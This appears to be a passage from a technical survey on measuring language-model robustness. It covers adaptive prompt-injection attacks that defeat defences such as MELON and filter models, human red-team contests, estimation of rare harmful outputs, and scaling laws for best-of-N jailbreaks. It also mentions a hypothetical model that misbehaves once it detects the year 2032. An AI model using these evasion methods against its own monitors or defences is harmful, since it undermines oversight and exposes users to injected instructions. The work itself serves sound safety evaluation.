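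| How the defence works | ASR of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| A separate filter model | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| A hidden check | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel above 80% |

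The filter results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the benchmarks differ between defences, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. But it shows that the earlier tests had established little. For example, MetaSecAlign had an attack success rate of 2% against a fixed set of attacks.

Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. MELON runs an assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same actions. The evolutionary search got past MELON 76% of the time without knowing how the check worked. When the attacker did know, it wrote planted text that made the assistant act differently in the second run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

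Nasr and colleagues say that prompt-based defences add no robustness, but this seems too strong for GPT-5 Mini. The search succeeded against it 75% of the time with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting. They expect a larger budget to close such gaps, but they didn't test that. The fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with or without a defence, so its results can't show whether the defences helped. The study also left out systems that plan their actions before reading outside text, because planted instructions cannot change the plan in most of the chosen scenarios. Its results are about defences that depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack.

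### Human red teams

A *red team* is a group that attacks a system to test it. Nasr and colleagues ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an assistant to encounter, watched its reasoning and actions, and tried again. They did not know whether a defence was in place.

The contest and the evolutionary search can be compared directly on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people could attempt a scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the human advantage may therefore come from having many people with different ideas.

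Most attempts failed. In the MELON challenge, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any model. The average success rate would make the defence look strong, but for the worst case it matters only that some submissions succeeded. Human testers are also expensive and seldom find the unnatural strings that a token search can find, so human testing cannot replace automated testing.

### Testing a model that is more capable than the tester

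Attackers who rely on persuasion may struggle against a target that understands the situation better than they do. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this with more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They removed the safety training from 22 open models, used them as attackers against 29 target models, and ran up to four attack methods on 50 HarmBench requests, with about 25 attempts per request. They measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

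If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, the *capability gap* is

δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

The gap is positive when the attacker is more capable. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues took the best ASR that each attacker achieved and fitted

ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = kδ + b

which gives an S-shaped curve. The slope k describes how quickly success changes with the gap, and b sets the ASR between equals. More capable models were better attackers and, mostly, harder targets. The exceptions were the three Llama 2 models and Llama3-8B, which were much more robust than their exam scores would suggest. Heavy safety training may explain this, but later Llama models returned to the general trend.

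Panfilov and colleagues then forecast the success of a human tester, whom they assigned a score of 0.898. They give k = 1.73 and b = −0.79 for the median curve without the four exceptions. But the coefficients they list for the individual targets, with the same exceptions left out, have medians of about 1.45 and 1.23. The two versions lead to very different forecasts:

| Target's exam score | ASR with the stated coefficients | ASR with the medians of the listed fits |
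|---|---|---|
| 0.898 (equal to the tester) | 31% | 77% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 53% |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 9% |

In both versions, attacks succeed less often as the target improves, but the forecast is too uncertain to show when human testing would stop being useful. It also relies on an exam score to measure attacking skill, but special training or better search algorithms, like those in *Claudini*, could make a weak model a much better attacker.

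In newer results, more capable models are not always safer. Fable 5.1 was less robust than its predecessor in Franco's test. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that size did not predict robustness across seven models, and that the models' ranking depended on how the evaluators measured success. However, size is only a rough proxy for capability, and seven models is a small sample.

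A falling attack success rate (ASR) may mean that the new model is harder for anyone to break, or that the tester's attacker is now too weak relative to it. An evaluator who uses the same attacker for every generation of models cannot tell which. A developer can keep the capability gap between attacker and target near zero by attacking a model with a copy that has no safety training. Outsiders can use the strongest open model available and repeat the test when a stronger one appears.

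### When to stop searching

A successful search can stop as soon as someone has checked the answer, at least if the question is whether a bad input exists. A failed search is harder to end. Before reporting that a system withstood an attack, an evaluator should be able to show that:

- the same search breaks the undefended model, and solves test cases with a known solution;
- it ran against the complete system, and the attacker knew how the defence worked;
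- several kinds of search, with fresh starts and with people among the attackers, have stopped finding new failures;
- the attackers were about as capable as the target, and spent at least as much as the threat model allows.

These conditions make a failed search more informative but not conclusive, since a search may stop improving because it is stuck. Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, yet people found successful attacks in scenarios where it never did.

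Even a large number of failed attacks doesn't prove that a defence is secure. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defended set-ups by having an attacker model try to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent random draws, the success rate per attack would be below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. But at a rate of 0.02%, another 15,000 attacks would still have a 95% chance of causing at least one leak. The limit also doesn't apply to a different attacker, who would draw from different inputs. A better reason to trust such a filter is that a program can check for a known secret exactly, but this holds only to the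 extent that the filter recognises every form in which the secret could appear.

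## Estimating the probability of a rare bad response

A successful search shows that a model can give a bad response, but not how often a user would get one. The plain way to measure the elicitation probability p of an input is to sample n answers and count the share that the judge rejects. Relative to p, the standard error of that share is

√((1 − p) / (n × p))

If the probability p of a bad answer is 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about a million answers to estimate p with a relative standard error of 10%. If p is one in a million, it takes 100 million. An evaluator who samples only 500 answers when p is 1 in 10,000 has a 95% chance of seeing no bad ones, and could then conclude only that p is probably below 0.6%.

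Safety-trained models often fail at rates this low. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five small open models, without a jailbreak. The table compares these answers with a single answer made of the most probable token at each step.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
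|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors may explain part of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 as harmful would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if the model always refused. This judge probably errs less often than that, since Olmo's figure was only 17.9%, but the judge's error rate may differ between models.

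### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* replaces the target model with a *proposal*, a model that gives bad answers often, and then corrects for the difference between the two. Let P(o) be the probability that the target gives the answer o, Q(o) the probability that the proposal gives it, and B(o) the judge's verdict, which is 1 for a bad answer. Multiplying and dividing by Q(o) changes nothing:

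p = Σ P(o) × B(o) = Σ Q(o) × [P(o) / Q(o)] × B(o)

But the second sum is an average over answers from the proposal. An evaluator can therefore sample k answers from the proposal, give each one the weight w(o) = P(o) / Q(o), and estimate

p ≈ (1/k) × Σ w(oᵢ) × B(oᵢ)

On average the estimate is exactly right, as long as the proposal can produce every bad answer that the target can.

Suppose the target gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001, and the proposal gives the same answer with probability 0.5. That answer's weight is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Among 500 answers from the proposal, about 250 are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001. The relative standard error is about 4.5%. Plain sampling would need about five million answers to reach the same relative error.

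Suppose there are two harmful answers. The target gives A with probability 0.00009 and B with probability 0.00001, but the proposal gives A only 0.1% of the time and B 49.9% of the time. The weight of A is 0.09, and the weight of B is about 0.00002. In 61% of runs of 500 samples, A never appears and the estimate is about 0.00001, ten times too low. In another 30%, A appears once and the estimate is about 0.00019. The average over many runs is still 0.0001, but a single run is very unreliable. Worse, a run without A looks precise, because it contains about 250 harmful answers with identical weights.

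The ideal proposal would give only bad answers, in the same proportions as the target. Every weight would then equal p, and one sample would be enough, but building such a proposal requires already knowing which answers are bad. A poor match matters more for long answers, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the target's probability is 5% below the proposal's at each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 0.00004, and if it is 5% above, the weight is about 17,000.

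### Unsafe versions of the target model

Angell and colleagues make their proposals by modifying the target model. They record its *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of this direction while the model writes makes it comply more often. Removing more of it produces more harmful answers but also makes the proposal less like the target, so the weights become more uneven.

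Two adjustments bring the proposal even closer to the ideal. One blends the unsafe model's token probabilities with the target's at every step. The other generates only the first few tokens with the unsafe model and the rest with the target, so the weight stops changing after the switch. Angell and colleagues choose the strength, the blend and the switching point by scoring many combinations on a tenth of the requests and keeping the one closest to the ideal proposal. They then use that one proposal for every request.

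Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 proposal samples with brute-force estimates from 10,000 plain samples on all five models. Most of the estimates agreed. They report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method also did at least as well as plain sampling in tests of flattery and invented facts on two of the models, with 20 harmless but leading questions for each.

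The brute-force check is weak at the probabilities where the method would be most useful. At 1 in 10,000, a run of 10,000 samples contains one harmful answer on average, so the relative standard error is about 100%, and 37% of such runs contain none. Angell and colleagues excluded requests whose brute-force estimate was zero, so the remaining estimates for such rare events will tend to be too high, and the comparison provides little evidence of how often the method reports a risk where there is almost none. The agreement is better evidence for probabilities near 1 in 1,000, although even there the brute-force estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

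The judge's false positives also limit how small a probability the method can measure. The method estimates the probability that the judge flags an answer, so if the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000, a true probability of 1 in 10,000 will look about ten times larger, regardless of the number of samples.

Even a perfect estimate applies only to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 of the requests. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for one paraphrase it was 19%. The largest of 25 noisy estimates will often be too high, so they checked some of the worst paraphrases by plain sampling. With 100 samples each, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of their worst paraphrases. Finding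 the worst case therefore still requires searching over inputs. These estimates could guide the search, because they can distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a thousand where single answers would show only refusals.

The method requires the model's weights, which developers have but outside evaluators of commercial models usually don't. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that can work from a model's outputs alone. It cuts a text at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours high-scoring texts. Repeating this moves the text towards rare outcomes, and reweighting recovers their original probability. The paper tests this method on a tiny model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to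 read.

With about 400 million tokens each, the rewriting method reached outcomes orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling did. Its estimates for the rarest outcomes had not stabilized, since doubling the number of steps changed some of them by nearly their full value. The method also needs a score that rises gradually, which a judge's yes-or-no verdict does not provide. The score can also be misleading, since many of the "hardest" texts were one nonsense syllable repeated dozens of times.

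### Rare inputs instead of rare answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a different probability. They make the model deterministic by always taking its most probable token, and draw the input at random. For an input distribution D, a model M and a target token t, they want

Pr[M(x) = t], where x is drawn from D

Wu and Hilton tested their methods on transformers, the standard type of language model, with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal strings, Python code tokens and English words, and drew the tokens in each input independently. They calculated reference probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs. For each distribution, they picked up to 256 output tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They gave each estimation method about 65,000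 runs of the model, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under plain sampling.

The first family of methods applies importance sampling to inputs. One version uses gradients to give more probability to input tokens that make the target more likely, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, adapting the suffix search of Zou and colleagues, so it can find combinations of tokens that are effective only together.

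The second family, *activation extrapolation*, can work without finding any input that produces the target token. Its main method, *quadratic logit decomposition*, records the activations just before the model's output for n random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent, combines every first part with every second part, and counts how many of the n² combinations would produce the target token. Suppose the target token requires an unusual first part and an unusual second part, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Among 65,536 inputs, about 6.5 have the required first part and about 6.5 have the required second part, but probably none has both. The 4.3 billion combinations include about 43 that have both, which gives the correct estimate of 1 in 100 million if the parts are independent. A simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between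 the target token's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton measure the error of an estimate q of a true probability p as

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This is zero for a perfect estimate, and larger for an underestimate than for an overestimate by the same factor. It is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table gives the average over the eight distributions.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
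|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, which did better than guessing, but none of the methods was accurate. An evaluator would get an error of 1.48 if every estimate were about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to other tokens whose probabilities they knew, and an evaluator facing an unknown risk may have no such cases. More samples improved the quadratic method only up to a point, which suggests that the remaining error came from the independence assumption.

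They still see promise in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find a bad input. Their example of a case where this fails is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but the probability of getting that string from a random input is easy to estimate at 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

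Later work has improved on sampling, but for much simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how each layer changes a mathematical description of the input distribution (its averages, correlations and higher-order statistics), without running any inputs through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, using as much computation as about 5,700 samples, the relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities down to about 1 in 570,000. However, these networks were untrained and had random weights. Wu and colleagues expect that trained networks will require information about how training shaped the weights, and they leave that problem open.

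### An estimate as a training target

Adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause bad responses and train the model on them, cannot use an input that nobody has found. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes training the model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe instead. If the estimate is a smooth function of the model's weights, gradient descent can reduce it even when every known input gets a safe answer. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests might never trigger the failure, but an analysis of the model's internals might show that it is possible.

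Wu and Hilton point out that training against an importance-sampling estimate over inputs amounts to adversarial training, since the estimate depends on bad inputs that the method has found. This favours extrapolation over importance sampling. So far there is little evidence for the alternative. Wu and colleagues used their sample-free estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

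The evidence that training should target rare failures is better for rare answers to known prompts. Standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when it samples one, which happens less often as the model improves. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second model to keep producing bad answers, and train the original model to make those answers less likely. In a test with one prompt and two-token answers, they could calculate the total probability of offensive answers exactly. Under standard training it fell quickly and then levelled off, while under the new method it kept falling to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

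Training a model to lower the estimate could make the estimate wrong instead of making the model safe. The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which a catastrophe occurs only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active with a probability of 1 in 100. The probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰ if the features are independent, but 1 in 100 if they always occur together. Training that rewards a low estimate could favour models whose features are linked in ways the estimate does not account for.

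The choice of input distribution can also determine the answer. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a jailbreak in a population of users of whom a fraction η are attackers. It uses *subset simulation*, which divides a rare event into more likely stages. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 can be divided into five stages with a probability of one in ten each, which takes about 100,000 samples instead of the ten million needed for plain sampling. But the paper also assumes that the overall probability is η times the attackers' success rate, which was 5% to 25% in its data. Plain sampling can measure a rate of 5% to within 10% of its value with about 1,900 samples. The event is rare mainly because the paper sets η as low as 1 in 1,000, and a tenfold error in η would cause a tenfold error in the result.

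The most serious objection for the worst case is that an adversary does not sample from the chosen distribution, D. Suppose D consists of random 20-token strings from Llama 3's vocabulary, of which there are about 10¹⁰², and that 10⁸⁰ of them are successful jailbreaks. A random string then works with probability 10⁻²², so the risk of accidental use is negligible, but an attacker can search for any one of the 10⁸⁰ strings that work. To rule out even one such string, an evaluator would have to prove that the probability is below 10⁻¹⁰² rather than rely on a best guess.

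The Alignment Research Center suggests treating the red team's whole method as the input distribution and estimating how likely it is to succeed, even if it has never succeeded before. This estimate would be more informative than a count of failed attacks, but it would apply only to that red team. For example, an accurate estimate of the success rate of the older search algorithms in *Claudini* would have been far too low for the new ones. Wu and Hilton also tested their methods only on inputs whose tokens were chosen independently of one another, whereas a red team chooses each attempt based on the model's previous answers.

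## Forecasting failures at larger scale from small tests

An evaluator who knows the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 queries doesn't know the highest probability among a million. Developers can run realistic prompts through a model before release, as OpenAI does, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method loses resolution when the behaviour is very rare. Forecasters instead look for a pattern in a small test that they expect to continue at a larger scale. The Gumbel-tail method, which Jones and colleagues published in February 2025, forecasts the highest elicitation probability among many different queries. Best-of-N scaling laws forecast how many requests an attacker will get the model to fulfil by trying each one repeatedly.

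### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, from −2.63 at one in a million to 0.37 at one half and 4.6 at 99%. It can take any value, so a line drawn through the scores never implies a probability below 0 or above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, among the highest scores,

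ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many kinds of data, the highest of a large number of independent draws follows one of three distributions after rescaling. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, in which the share above x is

1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β))

When x is large, the inner exponential ε is very small, so 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. The share above x is then about exp(−(x − μ)/β), whose logarithm is linear in x.

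To forecast the worst of n queries, take the score Q that one query in n exceeds. At that score S = 1/n, so

−ln n = aQ + b

Q = −(ln n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues print ln n − b in the last line, which doesn't follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the formula with the plus sign. Turning the score back into a probability gives

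−ln p = C × n^(1/a), where C = exp(b/a)

Since a is negative, −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold.

Suppose that p is 1 in 1,000,000 at the top 1% of queries and 1 in 10,000 at the top 0.1%. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by two thirds.

| One query in | −ln p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
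| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 0.065 |

Here a is about −5.7 and b is about −19.5. With the printed sign, the forecast for one query in 10,000 would be 0.994 instead of 0.002.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores by least squares. They estimate that a fraction i/(m + 1) of all queries score above the i-th highest of m scores. The ten scores span only a factor of ten in rarity, so small errors grow quickly as the line is extended to rarer queries. If the measured value at the top 0.1% were 0.00005 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would drop from 0.017 to 0.006.

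The theory doesn't guarantee a straight line over a long range. The maximum of many draws from a normal distribution also approaches a Gumbel distribution, but the normal distribution's own tail is curved. Its top 1% begins 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and its top 0.1% begins at 3.09. A straight line through these points puts the one-in-100,000 value at 4.62, but the true value is 4.26. Jones and colleagues support a Gumbel tail for ψ in particular by analogy with pretraining, where the logarithm of the loss falls steadily with the logarithm of the computation. They suggest that drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a form of optimisation. That makes the straight line plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments. The formula also implies that p approaches 1 as n grows, so it cannot describe a model on which no query ever works more than half the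 time.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. They tested these queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. A query's elicitation probability was the probability that the model would respond with a specific sentence containing the information, which can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling. Jones and colleagues divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast from a test set with the highest elicitation probability in the deployment set.

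The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and uses it to estimate the expected maximum. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low in 34% of cases and the baseline in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The next table gives the average errors, in orders of magnitude, for deployments of 50,000 queries.

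| Test queries | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| 200 | 1.82 | 2.26 |
| 500 | 1.71 | 2.23 |
| 1,000 | 1.37 | 2.26 |

With 100 test queries the method is hardly better than the baseline, probably because the ten highest scores make up a tenth of the data and give little information about the extreme tail. The errors are also very uneven. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

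The forecasts were much better in a smaller experiment that measured something closer to what an evaluator wants to know. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries, and counted the answers that contained a key piece of the harmful information. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability of such an answer in the test set would also be the highest in deployment gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. When a deployment query had a probability above 0.5 but no test query did, the forecast was above 0.5 three times out of four.

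The same fitted line can forecast other quantities. For the share of queries above a threshold that almost no test query had reached, the average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude, against 3.7 for the baseline. When 1,000 queries were used to forecast the aggregate risk for up to 500,000, the error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, against 2.5 for the baseline. The method was less useful for deciding whether a red team should spend its budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. It chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Its accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

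### Queries that the test set lacks

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues tested it only under these conditions, and only up to 900 times the size of the test set. Real attackers adapt, so their later queries may be far more effective than anything in the test set. Two papers describe ways to make the measured scores more precise, but the forecast still assumes that the unseen queries resemble the measured ones. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates to forecast the worst of some 5,400 unseen paraphrases from about 2,300 others, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes feeding another kind of rare-event estimate into the Gumbel-tail forecast.

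Even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, the test set can miss a rare and dangerous kind of query. If one query in 10,000 is of that kind, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test set contains none, the fitted line describes only the other queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic, taken from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

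Jones and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so at longer range. Schwarzer and Niekum trace this to how the method places the points on the line. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but that score's true rarity, averaged on a log scale, is about one in 1,800. The top scores are therefore too high for their assigned positions, which makes the line rise too steeply. Different positions would remove this bias, but no choice of positions can make up for a kind of query missing from the test set.

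Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, measure the forecast error, and adjust the model to reduce it, using only changes that lower the risk scores. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this method cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new inputs. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training against the risk directly. The developer still needs a training set large enough to contain the rare inputs.

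### Many attempts at the same request

A best-of-N attacker doesn't need a new query for every attempt. The attacker can keep altering one request at random, or keep resampling the answer. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reported that the attack success rate (ASR) after N attempts follows a power law,

−ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

and used it to forecast results from a tenth as many samples. The formula resembles the Gumbel-tail one, but it describes the share of requests broken, while the Gumbel-tail formula describes the probability for a single worst query.

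If each independent attempt on a request succeeds with probability θ, the request remains unbroken after N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N, which falls exponentially with N. The power law appears when θ differs between requests. Attackers break the easy requests early, and the hard ones that remain slow the decline in the fraction still unbroken.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, first posted in January 2026, assumes that θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1). Averaging (1 − θ)^N over this density gives

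unbroken share = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers. The reason for the power −α is that the requests still unbroken after N attempts are mostly those with θ below about 1/N. Near zero, the share of a Beta distribution that lies below 1/N is proportional to N^(−α).

With α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, attempts succeed 10% of the time on average. The share of unbroken requests is 20% after 100 attempts, 6.5% after 1,000 and 2.1% after 10,000. If θ were 10% for every request, only 0.003% would remain unbroken after 100 attempts.

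A larger α means that the share of requests left unbroken falls faster as attempts increase. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* says at one point that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but its formula implies the reverse. With α = 0.1, ten times as many attempts leave 79% of the unbroken requests unbroken, compared with 32% when α = 0.5.

### The SABER estimator

The same paper introduces SABER, short for "scaling-aware best-of-N estimation of risk". An evaluator makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The version that usually works best then starts from the measured share of unbroken requests and extends it:

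unbroken share at N = unbroken share at n × (n/N)^α

If 25% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.37, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 25% × 0.43, or about 11%.

The simple alternative is to treat each request's observed success rate as exact, which means a request with no successes in 100 attempts counts as unbreakable. But a request with θ = 0.005 has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000.

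The tests covered 159 HarmBench requests and all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER forecast the attack success rate (ASR) after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. It can also forecast how many attempts are needed to reach a given ASR. In one case, it forecast 466 attempts to reach 95%, and the actual number was 484.

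An error of one or two points looks small partly because many of the true rates were close to 100%. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the true ASR was 98.7% and the forecast was 96.4%, so SABER predicted that the attack would fail on nearly three times as many requests as it did. The forecast was too low in 9 of the 12 combinations, and the largest error was six points.

The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations, but 159 requests are too few to test the fit well for the very hardest ones. Some requests may be impossible to break, for example because a filter always catches them, in which case the ASR would level off below 100%. The paper gives an extended formula for this case. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes a curve of this general kind, an exponential that levels off as the attacker uses more computation. Such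 a curve would result if some requests never broke and all the others were equally hard.

All these calculations also require attempts that differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that N attempts provide little more information than one if the prompt never changes and the target always gives the same answer. It recommends reporting, for each request, the number of distinct answers divided by N.

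### Power law, crossover or rising exponent

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* had already noticed that for some models, such as GPT-4o, the ASR seemed to grow slightly faster than the power law. Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute have since proposed a different curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that under a strong attack the unbroken share falls as

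C × N^(−ν) × exp(−μN)

This falls as a power law at first and exponentially later. The exponential part appears if every request has at least some minimum probability θ₀ > 0 of succeeding on each attempt. The probability that all N attempts at a request fail is then at most (1 − θ₀)^N, which equals exp(−μN) with μ = −ln(1 − θ₀). If there is no such minimum, μ is zero and only the power law remains. With ν = 0.5 and μ = 0.01, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts cuts the power-law part to about a third and the exponential part by a factor of about 8,000.

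Halder and colleagues saw the faster decline when they added adversarial strings to requests to small open models such as Llama-3.2-3B. The power law held even under attack for GPT-Turbo-4.5, a stronger commercial model. They attribute the difference to how strong the attack is relative to the safety training, since a strong enough attack leaves every request with some risk.

Biroli disputes both curves. In the trap model of September 2026, borrowed from the physics of glasses, an answer has to cross two barriers to become harmful. One attempt succeeds with probability

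exp(−g − h/T)

or 1 if that is smaller. Here T is the sampling temperature, g is a barrier that belongs to the request, and h is a second barrier that changes with every random alteration of the prompt. Across requests, g follows a bell curve. For a given request, h follows an exponential distribution whose rate also varies between requests. The whole model has five parameters. Averaging over the alterations gives each request a success rate θ whose logarithm roughly follows a bell curve.

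Such a log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the exponent of the power law rises slowly with N. Biroli measured this local exponent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 400 requests, using the HarmBench judge.

| Attempts | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured exponent | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Trap model | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

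Keeping the exponent at its value for 100 attempts would overstate the unbroken share at 3,000 attempts by a factor of about two. With a large-β Beta distribution, the exponent also rises at first, but it levels off once N is well above β. A rising exponent would explain why SABER's forecasts of the ASR are usually too low.

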